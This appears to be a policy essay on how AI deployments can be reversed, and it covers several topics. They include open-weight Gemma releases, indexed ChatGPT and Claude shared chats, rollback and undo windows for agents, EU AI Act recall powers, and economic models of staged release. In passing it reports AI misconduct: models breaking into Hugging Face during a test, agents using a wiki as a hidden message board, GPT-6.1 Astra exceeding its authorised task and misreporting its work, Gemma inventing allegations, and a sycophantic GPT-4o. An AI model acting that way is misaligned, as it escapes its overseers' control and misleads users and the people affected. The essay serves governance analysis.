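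Blackburn was right that removing Gemma from AI Studio left existing copies running. The removal still helped somewhat with containment, because AI Studio was the easiest way for people without technical knowledge to use Gemma, and they were probably the most likely to take its answers as fact. Blackburn also told Google to shut its models down completely until it could control them. Google could shut down Gemini, which it hosts, but not the copies of Gemma that her letter described.

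She also noted that Gemini did not invent allegations when asked the same question, and concluded that Google knew how to prevent them. Part of the difference may come from tools outside the model, such as web search, which a bare copy of Gemma lacks. If Google built a version of Gemma less likely to invent allegations, only people who replaced their old copies would benefit.

### For and against releasing weights

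People who rely on a model may benefit when its developer cannot withdraw it. In *Gemma 3 API not working*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users reported that Gemma 3 had stopped responding through the API while Gemma 4 still worked. One user wanted Gemma 3 to stay because it had often done its tasks perfectly. Anyone running their own copy could keep using it, whether Google had retired the model or the service had failed. VentureBeat drew a similar lesson from the AI Studio removal, since Google did not say whether it had saved people's projects.

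A downloaded model can also serve as the fallback that many API customers lack. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, advises software teams to rehearse switching to a second supplier or a model they host themselves. A team that hosts its own model has to provide the computers and security, but the developer cannot withdraw the model at 90 minutes' notice.

Open weights also let researchers examine the model's internal workings, retrain it, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same version. A small model on a phone can process private text without sending it to a company.

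The argument for caution is that a model's risks may grow after release. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people keep finding ways to get more out of existing models, sometimes long after launch, such as connecting them to tools or building them into agents. Tests before release can only cover the methods known at the time. If a new method makes a hosted model dangerous, the developer can restrict the model, but the developer of an open-weight model can do little more than warn people.

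A staged release lets the developer correct problems for longer. The developer might offer the model through an API, then give the weights to a few partners under contract, and publish them only if no serious problem appears. However, a hosted trial will not show everything people can do by retraining the weights, and staging delays the benefits for researchers and small companies.

Holding back a model's weights achieves little if the model is no more capable than those people can already download. A long trial would be hard to justify for the smallest Gemma, which has 270 million parameters. If a model is well beyond anything available, a few months of hosted use before release seems reasonable, because it could reveal faults that nobody could correct once the weights were public.

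### ChatGPT conversations in search results

Text that people share from a chatbot can spread beyond their control, as released weights can. ChatGPT let users share a conversation through a link, and for a time they could tick a box to let search engines find the page. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had indexed over 4,500 shared conversations, some highly personal, even though users had to opt in and the option carried a warning. Some users may have thought they were only creating a link for a friend.

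OpenAI removed the option to make ChatGPT conversations discoverable on Google in summer 2025, shortly after the press reported the problem. Its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, said the feature gave people too many chances to share things by accident, and that OpenAI was working to get the indexed pages out of search results (Morris, 2025, *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*).

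Switching off the checkbox prevented new mistakes of this kind but did not remove existing pages from search engines' indexes, the stored lists of pages and their contents used to answer searches. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI added "noindex" tags to the shared pages so that search engines would not list them, and asked Google to remove those already listed. Tens of thousands of links disappeared from Google. The chats still appeared in Bing and DuckDuckGo for a while, according to APH Networks' *After Backlash, ChatGPT Removes Option to Have Private Chats Indexed by Google*.

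By then other people had copies. A researcher had collected nearly 100,000 of the indexed conversations, including what appeared to be confidential contracts, according to 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*. Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025) found 110,000 conversations on the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public archive of web pages. In one, a user in an Arabic-speaking country had asked for a story attacking the president and included details that could identify the user, who could face serious consequences if even one person in the wrong government office read it.

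| Where the conversation is | What could remove it | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | Noindex tags and removal requests | The chatbot company and each search engine |
| The shared page | Taking the page down | The chatbot company |
| A public web archive | A request to exclude the pages | The archive, usually after the site's owner asks |
| A researcher's collection | Deletion of every copy | Everyone who holds one |
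| A reader's memory or screenshot | Nothing reliable | Nobody can ensure it |

De-indexing corrects only the first row. It is still worth doing, because an employer who searches for someone's name is then much less likely to find the conversation. But it cannot make the conversation confidential again, because anyone with the address or a copy can still read it.

The archive's copies were easier to remove than they first seemed. Its director, Mark Graham, told Digital Digging that the archive would probably honour a request from OpenAI to exclude the pages, but that OpenAI had not made one. Hakan later reported in *Edition 5*, a newsletter on web research, that the archived chats no longer seemed to be accessible. OpenAI could therefore have reduced the exposure further by asking sooner. Excluding pages from the archive does not remove copies in private collections. Hakan also mentions a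 Washington Post analysis of 47,000 shared chats, so people were still reading such conversations well after the checkbox was removed.

Other companies had the same problem. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* reported on archived conversations from several chatbots. According to Nolan's (2026) *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*, shared Claude chats appeared in Google search results in July 2026, some reportedly containing names, addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. The search phrase that revealed them soon stopped working, but many of the pages were still online. Anthropic said that it does not give search engines a list of shared chats, and that third parties may archive anything users make public.

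How much a user can recover after a leak depends on what was exposed. If the key to a cryptocurrency wallet leaks, the owner can make it worthless by moving the funds to a new wallet before a thief takes them. A leaked password is also easy to change. A medical history or a confession can't be replaced, so the person has to live with the possibility that somebody has read it.

### Pictures and text that keep circulating

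The pictures that Gemini and Grok produced before their makers restricted them raise the same difficulty, because a platform can delete a post but not the copies that people have saved or posted elsewhere.

Labelling outputs when a model creates them makes later copies easier to find. The AI Act now requires AI-generated content to carry a machine-readable mark. Systems already on the market before August 2, 2026 had until December 2 to comply, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). A platform that can read the mark could look for copies of a harmful image without relying on victims to report each one. But Chan, Wei and colleagues caution in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) that people can strip identifying data from a file and may be able to remove watermarks. Outputs that people made before the company introduced the mark also lack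 it.

### Undoing what an agent has done

An AI agent can directly change other people's property and plans. Chan and colleagues propose rollback infrastructure, which would consist of tools and agreed procedures for cancelling or reversing what agents do, including a way for affected people to request a reversal. Banks already void fraudulent payments and social networks take down posts, but many other services have no such procedure, and existing ones may prove inadequate if faulty or hijacked agents become common.

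The simplest mechanism is an undo window, a delay before an action takes effect. An email program with a ten-minute window does not retrieve a message from the recipient. It keeps the message for ten minutes, and the sender can cancel it during that time. How much this helps depends on how quickly someone notices a fault and stops the agent:

N = r × (D − W)

If an agent performs r faulty actions per minute, someone stops it after D minutes, and each action is held for W minutes before it takes effect, then N = r(D − W) faulty actions have already taken effect by the time it is stopped. The formula applies when D is longer than W; otherwise every action can still be cancelled. If an agent sends one bad email a minute and its owner stops it after 45 minutes, a ten-minute window lets the owner cancel the last 10 emails, but the first 35 have already gone out. A longer window would stop more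 bad emails, but it would also delay every correct one. An operator could reasonably apply long delays to large payments and short ones to routine messages.

After the window closes, the operator needs compensating transactions. Suppose an agent pays €900 for the wrong flight and emails the itinerary to a client. The airline might refund €700, and the operator can send the client a correction. That still leaves a loss of €200, and the client may already have rearranged a meeting.

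Restoring the agent to a checkpoint, a saved copy of its earlier state, would not reverse the payment or unsend the email. The restored agent would also have no record of booking the flight and might book it again. The operator should therefore log external actions where a rollback won't erase them, and give each payment a unique reference so the bank can reject a duplicate.

Chan and colleagues argue that rollback tools are useful even if few organisations adopt them. This is true of actions inside one company, such as an agent's mistaken change to staff pay. Undoing an action that affects outsiders usually requires their cooperation, and they may have good reasons to refuse. For example, a shop that cannot tell which orders agents will cancel has trouble deciding how much stock to buy. Governments could intervene if the benefits justified it. US law, for instance, already lets consumers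 dispute fraudulent credit card charges.

Some outsiders might agree to reversals in advance. In one of the paper's examples, two users let their agents trade but agree that the deal is void if an independent monitor finds that one agent tricked the other into breaking its own safeguards. Both users then know the terms before they rely on the deal.

Easy reversals could also make people careless. If someone else bears the losses from an agent's mistakes, its developer and user have less reason to supervise it. Chan and colleagues suggest treating rollback like insurance, with the user paying a premium or a share of each loss. This seems sensible, because a refund often just moves a loss from the user to a merchant or bank.

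The researchers are less convincing when they include leaks of sensitive information among the actions that a standard undo procedure could address. Such a procedure might get a file deleted from a server, but it could not make a recipient forget what was in it. They recognise that no rollback can undo physical injuries, and they recommend preventing the actions that cause them or compensating the victim, which is also good advice for many leaks.

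Similarly, the administrator of a messaging service could delete a malicious message that spreads from agent to agent. This would protect agents that had not yet read it, but operators would still have to check each agent that had read it.

Two incidents in 2026 showed that much of the repair can fall to outsiders. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed in July that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. In September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, according to Cornelißen. OpenAI could stop its own agents and help investigate, but it had no right to edit the wiki or inspect Hugging Face's systems without permission. In both cases, the owners had to establish what had changed or let OpenAI do so.

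### Withdrawal and recall in the AI Act

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act distinguishes between withdrawing an AI system and recalling it. Withdrawal is any measure to prevent a system in the supply chain from becoming available on the market. A recall applies to systems that deployers have already received, and aims to have them returned to the provider, taken out of service or disabled. Providers are the companies that develop a system or put their name on it, and deployers are those that use it, except for people using it privately.

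A provider can withdraw or recall a hosted chatbot on its own servers. Withdrawing a downloadable model could end official downloads, but a recall would have to reach every organisation running a copy.

Who may order these measures depends on the product. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models such as GPT-6 and Gemma, which can do a wide range of tasks.

| Product | Who may order withdrawal or recall | Position in December 2026 |
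|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | The Commission, through the AI Office | Powers apply since August 2, 2026 |
| Systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines | The AI Office, with exceptions such as critical infrastructure | Amended rules in force since July 27, 2026 |
| Most other AI systems | National market surveillance authorities | Powers apply, but the main duties for high-risk systems do not yet |

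High-risk systems are those whose uses could seriously affect people, such as hiring or medical devices. As White & Case explain, the 2026 amendments postponed most duties for these systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products. The postponed duties include the provider's duty to correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules. Until then, authorities have fewer violations on which to base an order, although the bans on certain uses and most transparency rules already apply. National enforcement has also been slow to start. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had named their contact point to the Commission, according to 高.

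The AI Office must notify a country's relevant authority before it orders a system withdrawn or recalled there. If a company ignores an order for corrective action, EU law allows daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

For general-purpose models, a recall would normally come late in the process. According to Cornelißen, the Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and order the provider to reduce risks. Before issuing such an order, it usually holds talks in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and also apply to giving misleading answers and refusing access to a model.

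The Commission began with the mildest of these powers, the formal request for information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent the first requests on August 24, three weeks after the powers took effect. On September 11, when a journalist asked about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable. A recall would apply only to the model and would not remove the messages that OpenAI's agents had left on the wiki.

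### What a recall could do about copied weights

If the Commission ordered the recall of an open-weight model, the developer could take down its official download page and tell known customers to stop using the model. Cloud companies could remove it from their European services, and law-abiding businesses would probably switch to another model. New users would find it harder to get a copy, and many existing products would stop using it.

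Returning the file would achieve nothing, because the sender would still have the original. The useful part of the definition is disabling the system or taking it out of service, which the developer can do only if it knows who has the system. People who obtained the weights from someone else may never hear of the order. Copies outside the EU would keep running unless another government acted.

The legal definitions also leave gaps. Article 3 defines recall for AI systems made available to deployers, and a hobbyist using a model at home is not a deployer. The definition covers AI systems, not the models inside them, so it is not entirely clear what a recalled model's developer would have to do. A company that modifies the weights and sells the result under its own name may count as a provider itself, in which case authorities might need a separate order against that company.

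The European Parliament and Council of the EU say that when people get around the safeguards against sexual images, the provider must take corrective measures, but these need only be reasonable given how it distributed the system, including as open source. This avoids requiring the impossible, but it also means that publishing weights may reduce what a company has to do after an incident. That is a reason to be stricter about what the company must check before release.

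How well a recall worked would depend mostly on who was causing the harm. Ordinary people could encounter Gemma's false allegations by asking ordinary questions, often through a business's product. If businesses that obeyed the recall order accounted for 95% of such use, a recall might prevent most of the harm even if many copies survived. It might prevent almost none of the harm from a few people using the model to plan attacks, because they would have strong reason to keep their copies.

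## Deciding how far to widen when undoing is costly

A company cannot recall published weights, but it can choose when to publish them, and it faces a similar choice before every other step that widens deployment. While it waits, people go without something useful, but the company may learn more about what could go wrong before it decides.

### Quasi-option value

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to develop a natural area that nobody could later restore. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. If a government waits, it can use what it learns about the land's value to decide whether to develop it. Quasi-option value is the extra value that delaying an irreversible step has because one may learn something first.

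Even someone who does not dislike risk and cares only about average results should sometimes wait. Henry showed that a planner who treats the averages of uncertain outcomes as if they were certain will choose the irreversible option too often.

Delay has this value only if it brings information that could change the decision. If a company would publish its weights whatever its tests found, it gains nothing by waiting for the results.

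### A two-period example

Suppose a widening step has a 20% chance of being harmful. A safe step brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, and a harmful one causes a loss of 30 in each. These amounts include effects on the company, users and outsiders. After the first period, the company learns whether the step is harmful and can undo it at a cost of k.

If the company widens now, the first period is worth 2 on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30). In the second period, a safe step brings another 10, and the company undoes a harmful one:

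2 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2k = 10 − 0.2k

If the company has no way to undo the step, the second period is also worth 2, for a total of 4.

The company could instead spend the first period on a pilot too small to do much good or harm. If the pilot shows whether the step is safe, the company widens in the second period only if it is, and this plan is worth 8 on average. Widening now is therefore better only if k is below 10.

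Without the pilot, waiting would be worth 2, because the company would take the same gamble one period later. The pilot's information adds 6, which is the quasi-option value in this example. A company that ignored this value would compare 4 for acting now with 2 for waiting, and would take an irreversible step at once. Including it raises the value of waiting to 8, so the company should wait.

The choice also changes as k rises, which happens as users and partners come to depend on the step:

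| Cost of undoing | Value of widening now | Value of waiting for the pilot | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.6 | 8 | Widen |
| 6 | 8.8 | 8 | Widen |
| 10 | 8.0 | 8 | Equal |
| 14 | 7.2 | 8 | Wait |
| No way to undo it | 4.0 | 8 | Wait |

The company should plan with the cost of undoing it will face when it learns the truth, which may be much higher than the cost on launch day. Suppose this cost, k, is 2 at launch but has reached 14 by the time the harm becomes clear. A company that planned with the lower figure would expect 9.6 but get 7.2, so it should have waited.

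### What a pilot has to detect

If only wide use can reveal the harm, the company learns nothing from a pilot. Waiting is then worth 2, so widening now is better even when the step is irreversible.

Most pilots fall somewhere in between. Suppose a pilot would detect a harmful step with probability q, and the company goes ahead whenever the pilot finds nothing. Waiting is then worth 2 + 6q. If the step is irreversible, waiting is better than widening now when q is above one-third, so even a mediocre pilot can be worth the delay. If the step costs 14 to undo, q has to be above 87%.

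A pilot that finds no problem is useful evidence only if its participants behave like later users. More internal testing of Bing, for example, would probably have missed its fault in long conversations if testers had kept their conversations as short as before.

### Economic models of AI adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied similar reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. Sectors already using it may then be unable to switch back. One of their examples is ChatGPT in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after it became clear that it harmed learning.

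A sector should adopt the new technology when

annual gain > μ × λ × η × lifetime loss from being unable to switch back

Here μ is the probability that a disaster will ever happen, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it is going to happen, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and more sectors can safely adopt. The best path is to adopt gradually, slowly at first and faster later.

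Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% chance of disaster, an average wait of 20 years before it happens if it is coming, and a 50% chance that a sector cannot switch back. Full adoption then takes about 40 years, or almost 60 if the new technology improves faster. It takes longer because, in their economic model, a more capable technology also does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay loses relatively little.

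These periods depend heavily on how slowly society learns. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that one is coming has fallen only from 20% to about 8%. If a disaster would arrive after one month on average, the same formula gives full adoption in just under a year in the 40-year case. The result therefore supports widening gradually, but not spending decades rolling out a chatbot feature whose faults would appear within weeks.

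Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, questions Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that society learns about the harm as time passes, however little it uses the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which wider use makes harm more likely to be discovered.

| How society learns | If it can switch back | If it cannot switch back |
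|---|---|---|
| From use | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists may adopt somewhat in order to learn |
| In the lab | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists do not change |

Each entry is relative to a society that cannot learn. Optimists are those who, before learning more, think the technology's expected benefits outweigh its expected harms.

The earlier example shows why learning from use can justify a launch that looks bad at first. Suppose the chance of harm is 30% instead of 20%, and undoing the step is free. The company should expect to lose 2 in the first period, but what it learns is worth 7 in the second. Launching is worthwhile up to a 40% chance of harm, compared with 25% if the company couldn't learn from the launch.

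Gans's assumptions also support a partial launch when the company cannot undo the step. In his economic model, a launch at half of full scale has a 50% chance of revealing any harm. With the original 20% chance of harm, the best first stage is two-thirds of full scale. This is worth about 4.7, compared with 4 for a full launch and 2 for waiting. The exact share is not a reliable guide, though, because a company with hundreds of millions of users could discover a common fault by giving a new version to 1% of them.

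Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use could help people learn and suggest studying experiments in a few sectors, which narrows the disagreement. The better assumption depends on the harm. Attachment and lost skills can take months to develop, so a company may learn more by following a few hundred people for a year than by exposing millions for a week. Detecting rare failures requires scale, because if a fault occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a pilot needs about 300,000 for a 95% chance of including at least one case.

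### Taking reversible steps first

In both economic models, a company cannot change how reversible its steps are. In practice, it can often choose their order. If two steps would reveal the same fault, the company should first take the one that is easier to undo.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in isolated environments, deployment inside the company, and deployment to outside users. Staff are a convenient first group because the company can reach all of them and withdraw the model without breaking a customer's product. But they are unusual users, so their use may not reveal how a model affects someone who is lonely or 15 years old.

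Next, a company could admit a few approved customers. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with customers approved one at a time. A company could then open access to the general public, integrate the model into partners' products, and finally release the weights, if it plans to. Access for approved customers stays easy to undo only while the list is short and those customers treat their access as provisional. A large bank that rebuilds its customer service on a trial model can be harder to cut off than thousands of casual users.

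### Setting the evidence gate

The cost of undoing a step can also determine how much evidence a company needs before taking it. If b is the benefit per period, h is the harm per period and k is the cost of undoing, widening now is better than waiting for a fully informative pilot when the probability of harm, p, satisfies

p < b / (b + h + k)

With a benefit of 10 and a harm of 30, the limits are as follows:

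| What happens if the step proves harmful | Highest acceptable probability of harm |
|---|---|
| The company undoes it at a cost of 2 | 24% |
| The company undoes it at a cost of 14 | 19% |
| The harm continues for one more period | 14% |
| The harm continues for ten more periods | 3% |

The limits are high because the example's harm is only three times its benefit. They would be far lower for a step that could lead to deaths. They also fall sharply when harm continues for a long time, so releasing weights requires much stronger evidence than raising a message allowance.

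A company rarely knows these quantities precisely, but it can estimate them before a launch and write down what would change its mind. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* adds useful rules for testing. The developer sets the pass mark before seeing any results, freezes the version under test, and uses test data that played no part in building it. If the developer uses the results to improve the system, the next version needs new test data. Some requirements, such as limits on which tools an agent may use, are mandatory, so a high average score cannot make up for failing one.

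The gate should also come before the change that makes reversal difficult. For example, a company could run a new feature in its own app for three months before offering it to partners, so that most faults appear while only its own product depends on the feature. Once partners have built on it, the company will find it harder to act on a bad test result.

### Expiry dates, rehearsals and old versions

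When a company grants access without an end date, withdrawing it later requires an unpopular decision. With an expiry date, access ends unless the company decides to renew it. Suppose a company gives 50,000 users longer sessions for 90 days and says what results would justify an extension. If the company doesn't have those results by day 90, the old limit returns automatically. This should be less of a shock to users because they knew the terms from the start.

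An expiry date on access is safer than a fixed end date on a safety pause, because access ends if a review runs late. But this can also take away something that works well, and businesses may refuse to build on access that could end in 90 days. That reluctance is useful in early trials because it keeps dependence low. For an established service, the company would need to announce the result of each review well before the expiry date.

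If a company always renews access when it reaches its expiry date, users will reasonably treat it as permanent and come to depend on it. The company should therefore limit the number of renewals, then either make the feature permanent, with proper notice terms, or close it.

Rehearsing a rollback shows whether it works and how long it takes. A team could move 1% of traffic to the previous version of a model every few months and check that the rest of the product still works with it. It should time the whole process, from the order to withdraw the new version until users have a working substitute. Switching off the new version can take only a small part of that time. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI can stop a model's output in research runs within 35 seconds of an order, but research runs have no customers who need a replacement. By contrast,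 OpenAI's return to the earlier GPT-4o took about a day.

A rehearsal also requires a usable old version. Storing the weights is much cheaper than keeping enough servers ready to run them for everyone. A reasonable compromise is to keep the previous version in service for a small share of users until the new one has passed its first few reviews, and to store older versions with their prompts and settings. The company must also keep testing the old version against newly discovered attacks, because a rollback could otherwise fix one fault and introduce another.

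In the example, a company facing an undo cost of 14 should wait, which is worth 8. If these preparations reduced the undo cost to 2, widening now would be worth 9.6, so the company should be willing to spend up to 1.6 on them.

### A numerical reversibility gate

Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, turned reversibility into a number. Their system, GuardedAct, decides whether an AI's proposed repair to a failing online service can run automatically or needs human approval. It first simulates the repair to estimate how many other services it would disturb, giving more weight to busy ones. It then calculates a rollback confidence score:

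R = 1 − (B / Bmax) × (1 − r)

B is the estimated disturbance, Bmax is the largest disturbance among the repairs being considered, and r is a reversibility score from 0 to 1. Repairs that score at least 0.6 run automatically.

The reversibility scores are 0.90 for restoring an earlier configuration, 0.45 for limiting the rate of requests, 0.30 for redirecting traffic, 0.20 for gradually emptying a server of work and 0.10 for a restart. Cai and colleagues set them using 30 hand-labelled records of past recoveries, an average of six for each type of repair, which is a small basis for such precise figures. Hand-made ratings may also be too optimistic, as Sufi's review of the labels for AI agents' tools suggested.

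In 500 trials on a test version of a social network, GuardedAct damaged 5.2% of services that had been working before the repair, compared with 25.6% when the AI's repairs ran unchecked. It sent 35% of repairs to a person for approval. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 reduced the harm rate from 12% to below 2%, but the recovery rate also fell from 94% to 65% as more repairs waited for approval.

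The gate seems useful for server repairs, but its formula would work poorly for model launches. It compares each repair only with the alternatives, so a restart with a disturbance of 4 passes with a score of 0.64 if the largest disturbance is 10, and a restart with a disturbance of 40 gets the same score if the largest is 100. A low estimate of disturbance can also make up for a reversibility score near zero, and for released weights that estimate may be the least reliable part of the calculation. A launch gate should instead set an absolute limit on possible harm and require stricter testing when a launch is hard to reverse, whatever its predicted effect. It would also have to lower r over time as people came to depend on the new version.

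### Whether easy rollback encourages careless launches

A company may test less carefully if it knows it can go back, which is one objection to all this preparation. OpenAI's launch of the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite some testers' unease is a plausible example, since an earlier version was available. But OpenAI attributed the decision to its test results, so the case does not show that easy rollback influenced it. The company might have taken the unease more seriously if it had been about to publish the weights.

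The two-period example suggests that the bigger problem is who bears the harm. Suppose the company bears only a third of the harm, losing 10 per period instead of 30. If undoing costs 2, the company gains from launching at once whenever the probability of harm is below 45%, but society as a whole gains only when it is below 24%.

Making rollback harder would be a bad way to correct this. If undoing cost 14, the company's limit would fall to 33%, still well above the 19% that would be best for society. The company would also have no reason to undo a harmful step, because leaving it running would cost the company 10 and undoing it 14, so each careless launch would do more damage, though somewhat fewer would happen.

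It would be better to keep rollback easy and hold the company responsible for harm that a rollback does not undo. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax on use could correct the incentive if it equalled the expected damage that companies do not bear. The tax would be higher where switching back is less likely, but regulators would struggle to calculate it for each chatbot update. A more practical rule is to treat every rollback as a failure of the launch process and require the company to report which test should have found the fault. Companies should also test for effects that a rollback cannot undo, such as harm from dangerous medical advice, as strictly as if no rollback were possible.

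### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its programming agent, Codex, the following month. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and telling users what work it had done (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that it did worse than its predecessor on both. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the model had also become more persistent in completing tasks. Persistence is useful in an agent unless it leads the agent to continue when it should ask for permission.

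Holding the model back was much less disruptive than withdrawing it later would have been, because no member of the public had become attached to it and no customer's product depended on it. Users still had GPT-6 Astra, released that same month, so they lost only the improvement between the two versions. Having that alternative lowers the benefit of launching now. In the earlier formula, if that benefit falls from 10 to 3 and the loss from undoing is 2, the highest acceptable probability of harm falls from 24% to about 9%. A company with a good model already in service can therefore be stricter about launching the next one.

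After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems as possible reasons to block a launch, and this decision is good evidence that it sometimes does. But the September reports gave no test scores, pass mark or new release date, so outsiders could not tell how far the model had fallen short or what it would need to achieve before release. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, welcomed the decision but called for independent oversight. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the underlying problem, which is a good reason to use new tests before any relaunch.

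Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, objected that a private company should not be the one to make such decisions. The objection is strongest for steps that are hard to undo, because a regulator that disagrees afterwards can do little about them. If a company wrongly decides to launch a hosted model, an authority can at least order a restriction later.

Anthropic took a different approach on November 30, 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new frontier models until the company's misuse filters improve. The company can still give a model to a smaller group first. Limiting release this way is a reasonable response to misuse, because the risk depends largely on who has access, and a company can choose customers it trusts. It would have helped less with GPT-6.1 Astra, because an agent can exceed its instructions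 when working for a trustworthy customer too. A company needs to repair that kind of fault, or limit what the model can do, before even a small release.

### What safety frameworks promise about models in use

Many AI developers have published frontier safety frameworks, which set out how they will test for and respond to severe risks. Of the twelve companies covered in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), all but Cohere, Magic and NVIDIA had set conditions for halting deployment.

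The usual condition is that a model has a dangerous capability before the company has adequate safeguards. In its Preparedness Framework, for example, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. This promise applies mainly before release. It can matter for a model already in use if the company keeps testing after launch, as many of the frameworks envisage, and discovers that the model has crossed a threshold. But such a promise does not specify how quickly the company must restrict the model, what customers will use instead or what evidence would end the restriction.

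The thresholds also cover only some of the harms that have led companies to reverse a step. The second version of OpenAI's framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that can improve itself. It would not have required the GPT-4o rollback, and OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have gone further than it required. Google DeepMind's framework includes harmful manipulation and misalignment, which are closer to what has gone wrong with chatbots, but it covers them only where they could cause severe harm.

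These promises may also change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework after its Astra model approached the critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI also has a separate document for legal requirements, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which may define catastrophic risk differently.

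California's SB 53 gives the promises some legal force by requiring large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. This makes specific commitments more valuable to the public, but it also gives companies a reason to write vague ones. Regulators could reduce that incentive by requiring every framework to state who can order restrictions on a deployed model, how soon they must take effect and how often the company will rehearse them.
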